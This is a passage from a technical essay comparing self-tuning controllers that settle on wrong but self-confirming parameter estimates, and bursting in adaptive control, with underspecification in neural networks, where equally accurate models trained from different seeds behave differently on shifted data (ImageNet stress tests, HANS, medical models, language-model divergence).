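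Åström and Wittenmark, in *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (1973, reprinted 2001), proved for linear plants of any order that if the estimates converge, the regulator ends up with the law that an engineer who knew the parameters would have chosen. They called the result "somewhat surprising", given the bias in the estimates. However, Åström mentions that Ljung constructed cases in which the estimates do not converge. *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System* (Campi and Kumar, 1996) recounts a later proof by Becker, Kumar and Wei that estimates can converge to false values with positive probability while the minimum-variance law is still optimal. By 1975 engineers had tried self-tuning regulators on a paper machine and an ore crusher, and one such regulator had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

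### A false model that its own data confirm

Minimum-variance control treats the input as free. In practice a large input may use fuel or wear out machinery, so engineers often minimise the average of $y^2 + u^2$ instead. Let the true plant be

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

with shocks of variance 1. Under the law $u = -ky$ the loop becomes $y_{t+1} = (1-k)\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, and the average cost is

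$$\frac{1+k^2}{1-(1-k)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k^2 + k = 1$, so the best gain is 0.618 and the lowest cost is 1.618.

The regulator does not know the plant, and fits $y_{t+1} = a y_t + b u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. For any such model, the lowest average cost $p$ and the best gain $k$ satisfy

$$p = 1 + \frac{a^2p}{1+b^2p}, \qquad k = \frac{abp}{1+b^2p}.$$

Suppose the regulator has settled on the false model $a = 0.770$, $b = 0.5$. The formulas then give $p = 1.71$ and $k = 0.461$. With $a$ and $k$ taken to four decimal places, the false model predicts a loop coefficient of $0.7696 - 0.5\times 0.4608 = 0.5392$. The true plant with the same gain has the coefficient $1 - 0.4608 = 0.5392$, so the false model predicts the loop's behaviour as well as the true one does. But the average cost is 1.71, about 5.6 per cent above the optimum, and the regulator cannot learn from further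 data from this loop that a better gain exists.

A regulator can settle on such a model even when the true one is also available. Suppose it chooses between just these two, always using the one with the smaller total of squared prediction errors. While it uses the true model, the gain is 0.618, and the true and false models predict the next output to be $0.382y$ and $0.461y$ respectively, so the true model's total tends to grow more slowly. But each observation changes the difference between the totals only a little, and an unlucky run of noise can easily put the false model ahead. The regulator then switches to the gain 0.461. From then on both models make the same predictions, so their totals grow equally and the false model stays ahead.

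Borkar and Varaiya found the first example of this kind in 1979, for systems that jump at random between a finite number of states. Kumar showed in 1983 that it also happens for linear plants with quadratic costs when the regulator has a finite list of candidate models. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, treat a continuous range of candidates. They show that for almost every true plant, the least-squares estimates converge, and any remaining error lies in directions about which the data carry only a finite amount of information. Noise alone doesn't solve the problem. In the example, noise keeps $y$ moving, but the feedback always sets $u$ to $-0.461y$, so the pair $(y,u)$ stays on a single line, and adding any multiple of $(0.461, 1)$ to $(a,b)$ leaves every prediction unchanged.

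There is a whole curve of such self-confirming models. Some of them are much more costly than the one above:

| Model $(a,b)$ | Gain it recommends | Loop coefficient, predicted and actual | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.784, 0.137) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| (0.770, 0.5) | 0.461 | 0.539 | 1.71 |
| (1, 1), the truth | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.62 |
| (1.6, 1.8) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.67 |

In every row the predicted cost equals the actual cost, since the predicted and actual loops are the same. No actual cost can be below the true optimum of 1.618, so none of these models can predict a lower cost. Campi and Kumar use this argument to show that self-confirming errors are always pessimistic. If a model predicted a cost of 1.4, the actual cost would be higher, and the data would count against the model. But a model that overstates the lowest achievable cost can go uncorrected, because the regulator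 never tries the gain that would refute it. Engineers can counter this by deliberately varying the input or by biasing the estimates towards models with low predicted costs.

### Why the error is harmless when the input is free

If the cost no longer includes $u^2$ but the plant and the kind of model stay the same, the best gain for a model $(a,b)$ is $a/b$, which makes the predicted loop coefficient $a - bk$ zero. The data confirm the model only if the actual coefficient $1-k$ is also zero, so $k = 1$, which is the optimal gain. The self-confirming models are therefore those with $a = b$, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$ or $(3,3)$. There are still infinitely many, but they all give the optimal gain.

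With this change, the model $(0.770, 0.5)$ no longer fits the data. It gives a gain of 1.54 and predicts that successive outputs will be uncorrelated. The actual loop coefficient is $-0.54$, so the outputs tend to alternate in sign, and least squares will correct the model.

van Schuppen (1994), in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, generalises the comparison by distinguishing three loops. The "real" loop is the true plant with the controller designed from the estimates. The "imaginary" loop is the estimated plant with that same controller, and the "ideal" loop is the true plant with the controller an informed engineer would choose. Good estimation makes the real and imaginary loops behave alike, but the engineer wants the real loop to perform as well as the ideal one. Under stability and related conditions, van Schuppen proves that agreement between the real and imaginary loops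 is enough for minimum-variance control. It is also enough for pole placement, in which the engineer specifies how quickly disturbances should die away. For quadratic costs that include the input, he finds that it is enough "only in exceptional circumstances". In the example above, the truth is the only model on the curve that recommends the gain 0.618.

He conjectures that agreement is enough exactly when the closed loop's output determines the value of the objective. The example makes this plausible. If successive outputs are uncorrelated, the regulator has removed everything predictable, so the data are enough to establish that no other controller could achieve a lower variance. When the objective also penalizes the input, the best gain depends on how strongly the plant would respond to a different input, and data from one fixed gain don't contain that information. The engineer may have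 it from another source, though. If $b = 1$ is known in advance, agreement between the loops gives $a - k = 1 - k$, so $a = 1$ and the best gain can be computed.

### How slow drift leads to a burst

In the examples above the wrong estimate stays put and the loop remains stable. Disturbances can instead push an estimate slowly in one direction until the loop becomes unstable. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, study this in a plant with one unknown coefficient $a$ and a constant disturbance $d$, such as a misaligned actuator might cause:

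$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + u_t + d.$$

The controller $u_t = -\theta_t y_t + r$ would make the output equal the constant reference $r$ if $\theta = a$ and there were no disturbance. Let $\psi = \theta - a$ be the parameter error, and suppose first that $r = 0$. With their update law at unit speed,

$$y_{t+1} = -\psi_t\,y_t + d, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{y_t\,y_{t+1}}{1+y_t^2}.$$

While $\psi$ is between $-1$ and 1, the loop is stable and the output stays close to $d/(1+\psi)$. Successive outputs have the same sign, so their product is positive and $\psi$ rises by about $d^2/(1+\psi)^2$ at each step. If the estimate starts at the true value, the loop takes about $7/(3d^2)$ steps to reach the edge of stability at $\psi = 1$, or about 230 steps for $d = 0.1$ and 23,000 for $d = 0.01$. During this time the output falls from $d$ to $d/2$, so an engineer who monitored only the error would see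 it shrink as the loop approached instability.

Once $\psi$ exceeds 1, the output starts to alternate in sign and grow, which is the burst. The alternating signs make the update law lower $\psi$. When the output is large, the disturbance is negligible by comparison, and the update changes $\psi$ to roughly $\psi/(1+y^2)$, which is close to zero. The burst therefore supplies the missing excitation and almost restores the true parameter. The loop becomes stable, the output dies down, and the drift begins again.

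Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) link slow drift of this kind to small time constants that the engineer's model omits. They describe the instability as a new phenomenon that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not show. A fixed controller with $\psi = 0$ would hold the output at $d$ indefinitely, so in this example adaptation itself makes a stable loop unstable.

### Is weak excitation the whole cause?

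*Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) showed that several widely used algorithms can burst. It attributed the bursting to reference signals that are not persistently exciting, and proposed inputs with richer spectra as the remedy. A reviewer of the paper objected that other algorithms, described in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich, do not have this problem.

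España and Praly argue that persistent excitation is not enough if it is weak. With one unknown parameter, any non-zero constant reference is persistently exciting. The output can equal $r$ only if $\psi = d/r$, and the loop coefficient is then $-d/r$. If the disturbance is larger than the reference, the only estimate that gives zero error makes the loop unstable. For small disturbances, they find three patterns:

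| Reference and disturbance | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| $r$ larger than $d$ in size | the desired operating point is stable, with no recurring bursts expected |
| $r$ smaller than $d$, same sign | bursts may occur; España and Praly conjecture that they give way to a steady two-step oscillation |
| $r$ smaller than $d$, opposite sign | bursts or other oscillations may persist, and some solutions grow without bound |

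They also point out that when a regulator holds its output near zero, the reference is small and, in good conditions, so is the disturbance. The ratio of reference to disturbance can therefore change a great deal, which can change how the loop behaves. Both sides expect a sufficiently strong and varied input to prevent bursts, which narrows this part of the dispute.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, attributes bursts of prediction error to the objective of the estimation. Many algorithms have a property that seems desirable, which is that if the signals are persistently exciting and some parameter value fits the data perfectly, the estimate converges to that value. Suppose the true relation is $y = w + d$, where $w$ is a measured signal and $d$ is a disturbance. If $w$ never exceeds 0.01 in size and $d$ happens to equal $3w$, then $y = 4w$ exactly, and any algorithm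 with this property converges to 4 instead of the true value, 1. If the disturbance then disappears and $w$ rises to 1, the prediction error is 3, a hundred times the largest disturbance. A smaller disturbance could produce the same wrong estimate if $w$ were also smaller at the time. The worst-case burst therefore depends on the range of possible parameters and how large $w$ later becomes, and does not shrink with the disturbance.

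He also simulates a control loop in which the ideal gains on the reference and the output are 1 and $-1$. For 85 time units the reference is very small, and the disturbance imitates a plant more strongly damped than the real one. The estimates move towards 1 and 4, the right gains for the imitated plant. The disturbance then stops and the reference jumps to 1 for 15 time units. On the real plant these gains give a loop of roughly $\dot y = 4y + r$, which is unstable, and the output bursts. When Tsakalis repeats the two phases, the bursts do not die out. He chose the disturbance to cause bursts, so the simulation shows a limit on what an algorithm can guarantee but is not evidence that bursts are common. In España and Praly's example, however, a constant offset is enough to cause them.

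Random noise can also cause bursts without any steady drift, even when a parameter estimate is right on average. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström notes that adaptation feeds sensor noise into the loop's coefficients. He considers a first-order system whose coefficient is stable on average but fluctuates randomly. The output occasionally makes large excursions, and its variance is infinite if the fluctuations are strong enough.

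One remedy is to give up the objective that Tsakalis criticises by using a dead zone, as Zha and Zhang's design does. In España and Praly's example with $r = 0$, the dead zone keeps the loop from drifting out of the stable range only if it extends at least $|d|$ on either side of zero, so the engineer must know a bound on the disturbance. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone made the bursts considerably smaller but raised the average error, because the controller stopped correcting errors it could have removed.

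### When the task, the controller or the plant changes

An estimate that is harmless for one task may cause errors in another. Recall the plant with $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, where the regulator's estimate of 0.8 gave the best possible control around zero. That number is the sum $a + c$, and holding the output near zero requires only the sum. If the output must follow a reference $r_t$ instead, the best law is

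$$u_t = r_{t+1} + c\,r_t - (a+c)\,y_t,$$

which also needs $c$ on its own. Suppose the engineer freezes the estimate at 0.8, ignores $c$ and asks for a constant output of 10. The average output is then only 7.7. Nothing in the plant has changed, and the regulator was optimal until the request.

*Self-Tuning Trackers* (Kumar and Praly, 1987) works out which noise coefficients each task requires. Tracking a general reference requires all of them, but only their sum is needed when the reference is constant. Under the paper's assumptions about the plant and the noise, a regulator that includes the right terms and keeps adapting still reaches the minimum average squared error for any bounded reference. A change of task may therefore do only temporary harm if adaptation continues, but if the estimate is frozen, its errors can't be corrected.

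A new controller can be more dangerous than a new reference. The self-confirming model $(0.784, 0.137)$ gives a stable loop and correct predictions as long as the regulator uses the gain 0.25. If the engineer later decides not to penalize the input and computes a new gain from the same model, the result is $0.784/0.137$, or about 5.7. On the true plant, this gain gives a loop coefficient of $-4.7$, and the output grows almost fivefold at each step. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists among the field's general lessons that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change of controller that the adaptation itself suggests may cause instability.

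The plant may also change while the signals are too weak to show it. Suppose $y = \theta^* w$, and the true $\theta^*$ moves slowly from 1 to 4 while $w$ is zero. The prediction error stays at zero, so an estimate that started at the correct value of 1 stays there. When $w$ returns to 1, the error jumps to 3. Tsakalis proves that slow changes of this kind can cause repeated bursts even without disturbances, and that a dead zone does not always prevent them.

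## Do equally accurate neural networks behave alike on new kinds of data?

Most neural networks stop learning once they are in use, so they cannot correct errors left over from training, just as a controller with frozen estimates cannot correct its own. A large network has no true weights to compare its weights with, but an engineer can retrain it, changing only the arbitrary choices, and check whether the two versions agree.

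### One pipeline, trained many times

D'Amour and colleagues used the same basic experiment to test image classifiers, medical models and language models for underspecification. They trained each pipeline several times, varying something that should not matter, usually the random seed, and confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they gave the models stress tests, such as damaged photographs or data from a single group of patients, and measured how much their scores varied. A drop shared by all the models would not be enough to show underspecification, since a conflict between training and deployment data could also cause it.

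"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" checks three things about the spread in equally accurate models' scores on new kinds of data. The spread should be large compared with the spread in held-out scores, or with the gaps between rival architectures. The scores on new data should be hard to predict from the held-out scores, because otherwise the ordinary test could have picked out the best model. The paper mostly measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The differences between models should also be systematic, meaning that they would recur on fresh data of the same kind.

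Their clearest results come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with different random seeds. They also took 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned each on ImageNet, which means training it further on a narrower task. The BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the new weights were initialised.

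| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' scores vary about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart. More data and a bigger network raise every average in the table but do not eliminate the variation between models. Under altered contrast, the BiT models vary more than the ResNets.

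The average fall in accuracy is much larger than the spread between seeds. Pixelation lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points whichever seed the engineer uses, so the seed explains only a small part of the failure. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set. Runs that share an architecture, an optimiser and a dataset can share a bias, as the two-weight example showed.

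The result in the last row of the table is less clear because the standard deviations are small. This row covers ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. To test whether the differences were real, D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread with what they would expect if the errors fell at random among the runs. Chance would rarely produce so much variation on ObjectNet ($p = 0.002$ for ResNet-50, and lower for BiT), but it easily accounts for the variation on ordinary ImageNet ($p = 0.20$ and $0.47$). Two ResNet-50s also gave different answers to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images, against 25 per cent of ordinary images from the same classes. Part of that increase reflects lower accuracy, since two models that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

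### Medical models and small samples

The same experiment on medical models is closer to a real decision, but the samples are smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested the resulting models on a type of camera that was missing from the training data. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set, and a statistical test that allowed for the different numbers of images (287 against 3,712) gave $p = 0.007$. They also compared the risk estimates of two of the models with the actual frequency of disease. The two were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras but differed noticeably on the new one. The experiment covered only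 ten models and one new type of camera, but a clinic that used the system with an unfamiliar camera would face the same problem.

Their evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of a dermatology model varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation groups of that size would produce by chance:

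| Skin type | Test cases | $p$-value for the extra variation |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV looks systematic. Four independent tests on pure noise would give at least one p-value that low about 11 per cent of the time, so this result justifies little beyond collecting more data. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

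Another test used models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. These records contain physiological measurements but also reflect hospital routine, such as the hour at which staff order a blood test. The team trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network types, then shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. In two models that differed only in seed, the changes reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly about different patients or different times in their stay. The team acknowledges that time of day carries some information about kidney function, so a model that uses it is not necessarily wrong. But the training procedure did not determine how much a model relied on it, so this varied with the random seed.

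### Language models that learn different rules

The largest differences between runs come from a language experiment that predates the term "underspecification". In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples.

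In the training data, a sentence that follows logically from another tends to reuse its words. A model can therefore do well by learning something about grammar or by counting shared words. HANS, a test set that McCoy had helped to design, distinguishes models that use grammar from models that count words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. In the rows below MNLI, the right answer is always that the second sentence does not follow from the first, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

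| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The runs had similar accuracy on the held-out MNLI data, and any two gave the same label to 93 per cent of the examples. An engineer who looked only at MNLI would have no reason to prefer one run to another, although one labels most swapped sentences correctly and another gets every one wrong.

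McCoy and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT performed reasonably consistently across runs on five of the six main HANS categories. The table breaks down the sixth, and even there every run failed on passives. But the consistent categories also contain some variable parts. On sentences such as "unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", accuracy ranged from 14 to 70 per cent when the question was whether the senators ran. Whether runs look alike therefore depends a good deal on how finely the tester divides the examples.

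McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, so small chance differences determine which one a training run reaches. This fits a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models, reported in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Sorting the models by success on the word-overlap sentences gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their basin in the loss landscape. In the two-weight example, by contrast, the perfect fits formed one continuous line.

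All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining might produce still more variation. D'Amour and colleagues later pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, again changing only the seeds. The resulting 100 models all scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on MNLI, but models from different pretraining runs differed systematically on HANS and most of the other stress tests. Held-out accuracy barely predicted HANS scores (a rank correlation of 0.07) but was moderately predictive of performance on misspelled sentences (about 0.4).

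They used the same five pretrained models to study gender stereotypes. One task was to score the similarity of two sentences. For each profession, they measured how much closer the model rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to a sentence such as "a doctor is walking". They then correlated this difference with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model whose scores didn't depend on gender would show no correlation. The 100 fine-tuned models had correlations from 0.3 to 0.7, though their scores on the task ran only from 0.87 to 0.90. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, the correlations ran from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. Accuracy and stereotyping were only weakly related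 in both tasks, which suggests that a model can do the task well without relying strongly on gender.

Comparing models by testing only one copy of each can be misleading. On StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes in language models, the five pretrained copies differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the first and sixth models on the public leaderboard at the time.

### How much of the variation is noise?

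Two runs can also get different scores because a test set is finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated this effect from real differences in quality. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points.

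He then split the 10,000 test images into halves. If some seeds produce better networks, runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by just 0.02 points, so their high scores were mostly due to luck with the particular images in the first half.

The errors turned out to be almost independent. One test image, for instance, was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. Independence predicts that 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the fraction of runs that get image $i$ wrong, independent errors on $n$ images give the test score a variance of

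$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Only variance beyond what the formula predicts indicates that some runs are better than others. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From this small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points across runs.

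Fully trained copies of an ordinary image classifier differ even less in underlying accuracy than in test scores. They still disagree about individual images, even when their training starts almost identically. When Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 passes through the data, the new network disagreed with the old one on 5.14 per cent of test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks trained from entirely different seeds.

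On shifted data, the result changes. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varies on five kinds of images:

| Test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
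| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

Correcting for noise removes most of the variation on familiar data but leaves substantial variation on unfamiliar data. Jordan lists shifted data as an exception to his main conclusion and says the cause is unknown. His work therefore supports the central claim of D'Amour and colleagues, although the differences he found are modest. On sketches, the standard deviation is 0.257 points, so it takes about 50 runs to find two that differ by more than a point.

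His formula also provides a check on the earlier results. Because $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is at most 1/4, independent errors produce a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. This limit is 0.22 points for the 50,000 pixelated ImageNet images, on which the ResNet-50s varied by 2.4 points. Even for a test of only 100 sentences, the limit would be 5 points, but the standard deviation on McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences was 17. Such noise cannot explain either result. For the 109 cases of skin type V, however, the limit is 4.8 points, which is why the results for that group were so uninformative.

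If the small differences in held-out accuracy between fully trained classifiers are mostly noise, a weak correlation with stress-test accuracy is almost guaranteed. The check for unpredictability is then less convincing, and the argument has to rest on the size and regularity of the stress-test differences. Some pipelines do vary in held-out quality. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small dataset, he estimated a true standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version.

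### When accuracy on one dataset predicts accuracy on another

Held-out accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy on shifted data, even though equally accurate models can behave very differently. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. On suitably rescaled axes, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy across 219 ImageNet models ($R^2 = 0.996$), and for 98.4 per cent of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years. The models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing the size of the training set, the length of training or the hyperparameters moved a model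 along the line.

This is compatible with the seed experiments. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from poor to excellent, and better models tend to be better everywhere. The seed experiments instead compare models of similar quality. Both Miller and Jordan used ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and across Jordan's 1,000 runs of a single pipeline, accuracy on one accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the other. An engineer who switches to a better architecture can expect a gain on both, but one who picks the best of many seeds on ImageNet should expect almost no gain on ImageNet-V2.

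Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, and the inputs in each are spread equally in all $d$ directions around a mean of $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has an accuracy of $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. The two accuracies then satisfy

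$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line, the same for every classifier. The last factor measures how closely the weights align with the shift. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this factor is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ and the classifiers stay close to the line.

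The result holds only if the shift is unrelated to the weights. Someone who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to point directly against it, and then the last term is no longer small. The data must also vary equally in every direction. In the two-weight example they did not, so even weights as large as $(50, -48)$ fitted perfectly. Adding independent noise of standard deviation $s$ to each input adds noise of standard deviation $1.4s$ to the output with weights $(1,1)$, and $69s$ with weights $(50,-48)$. Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in real images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in all directions to CIFAR-10 photographs, but 0.93 when they shaped the noise to vary as the photographs do.

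They also reported other exceptions, the most serious in tumour detection on tissue samples from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95 per cent held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on these samples. Random seeds can't fully explain this variation, because it remained when they averaged ten runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation considerably but didn't eliminate it.

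They suspect that part of the variation arises because images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so a large test set contains few independent cases. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, near-duplicates in the test set increased the variation. HANS calls for the same caution, because a thousand sentences with the same grammatical construction are closer to one test case than to a thousand. A model that scores zero on them does fail on that construction, but the score is a poor measure of its grasp of grammar in general.

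*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports that on several datasets, models with better held-out performance did worse on shifted data. In such cases, researchers who follow the usual practice of choosing the model with the best held-out score will reliably miss the best model for deployment, and will never see the inverse pattern. This problem differs from the one D'Amour and colleagues describe, because when good performance on shifted data requires giving up some held-out accuracy, no choice among the near-optimal models will help.

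An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of shift to expect, and can't learn this from the held-out score. Miller and colleagues suggest that a line found for one shift is likely to hold for similar ones, which is reasonable if data from at least one of them is available.

### Language models from different seeds

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can compare two models in more detail than by counting right answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between models' predictions:

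$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

This measure is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every token $s$, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Fehlauer and colleagues followed five training runs from start to finish at each of five model sizes, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

At first the models all predicted every token with nearly equal probability. Between about steps 16 and 256 they converged sharply, as each learned how common the different tokens are. They then diverged until about step 2,000, while they were starting to use context. Their average prediction error kept falling as they diverged, so they were still getting closer to the true distribution of text. After that they slowly converged again. The larger models did so faster, and the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

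Agreement also depended on the kind of word. By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they disagreed more than they had before training. An average over ordinary text gives most weight to common tokens, so it can hide disagreement about the rarer words that carry much of a text's content.

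Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions, but their tests don't establish that very large models would agree almost perfectly on new kinds of data. Their main test used text from the same source as the training data, and the seed experiments on images also found the best agreement when the test data came from the same source as the training data. A second test, on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, showed broadly the same phases. Neither was a stress test like HANS, which was designed to separate two rules that fit the training data equally well.

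There is also evidence that different seeds can lead to similar internal organisation. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four copies of a two-layer model with only 3 million parameters. They measured how strongly each of its 16 attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, is involved in predicting each token. They then mapped the tokens so that those with similar profiles lay close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings, numbers or repeated phrases, occupied much the same regions in all four copies, and the maps developed in similar ways during training. This is compatible with the finding that the smallest models never reconverge, because two models whose components have similar roles can still assign different probabilities to a rare word. A shared layout on ordinary text also doesn't show how the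 copies would handle text of another kind.

The largest model in these two studies has 410 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Extending the comparison to those systems would mean repeating all of pretraining several times, at much greater cost. Varying only the fine-tuning is cheaper, but it misses differences that arise during pretraining, and D'Amour and colleagues found that these differences persist after fine-tuning in BERT.

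## How closely do the two cases correspond?

When a model is linear in its parameters, the same mathematics explains why a controller can settle on wrong gains and why a trained model can fit its data with wrong weights. But neural networks aren't linear in their weights, and their training usually ends before they are used. They also may not have a correct set of weights.

### One formula for both

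Suppose the truth is $y = \theta^{*\top}x$ plus independent noise, and the fitted model has parameters $\theta$ with error $d = \theta - \theta^*$. For an input $x$, the model's prediction is off by $d^\top x$. Squaring this and averaging over the training distribution gives the excess loss, the part of the squared error that noise doesn't explain:

$$\mathbb E\big[(d^\top x)^2\big] = d^\top S\,d, \qquad S = \mathbb E\big[xx^\top\big].$$

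The excess loss is zero exactly when $Sd = 0$, that is, when $d$ lies in the null space of $S$. This space contains the directions in which the training inputs have no component, and within it $d$ can be arbitrarily large. If later inputs have a different average outer product $T$, the same model has excess loss $d^\top T d$. An error in an unidentified direction therefore increases the loss only if the new inputs have some component along that direction.

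In the two-weight example, the true weights are $(2,0)$ and $x_2 = x_1$ throughout training, so every entry of $S$ is the same and its null space is the line spanned by $(1,-1)$. For new inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are assumed independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so $T$ is the identity matrix.

| Weights | Error $d$ | Excess loss in training | Excess loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
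| (2.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (50, −48) | (48, −48) | 0 | 4,608 |

In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) derive a term of this form as one part of a model's excess loss on new data. Another part comes from noise in the training labels, and a third from any change in the true relation between $x$ and $y$. Such a change is the conflict between training and deployment that D'Amour's team distinguished from underspecification.

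For a controller, we average over time instead of over examples, and the vector $w(t)$ of signals that multiply the parameters replaces $x$. Persistent excitation guarantees that the average of $ww^\top$ over any window of a fixed length has no null space, so every parameter error produces a discrepancy in every such window.

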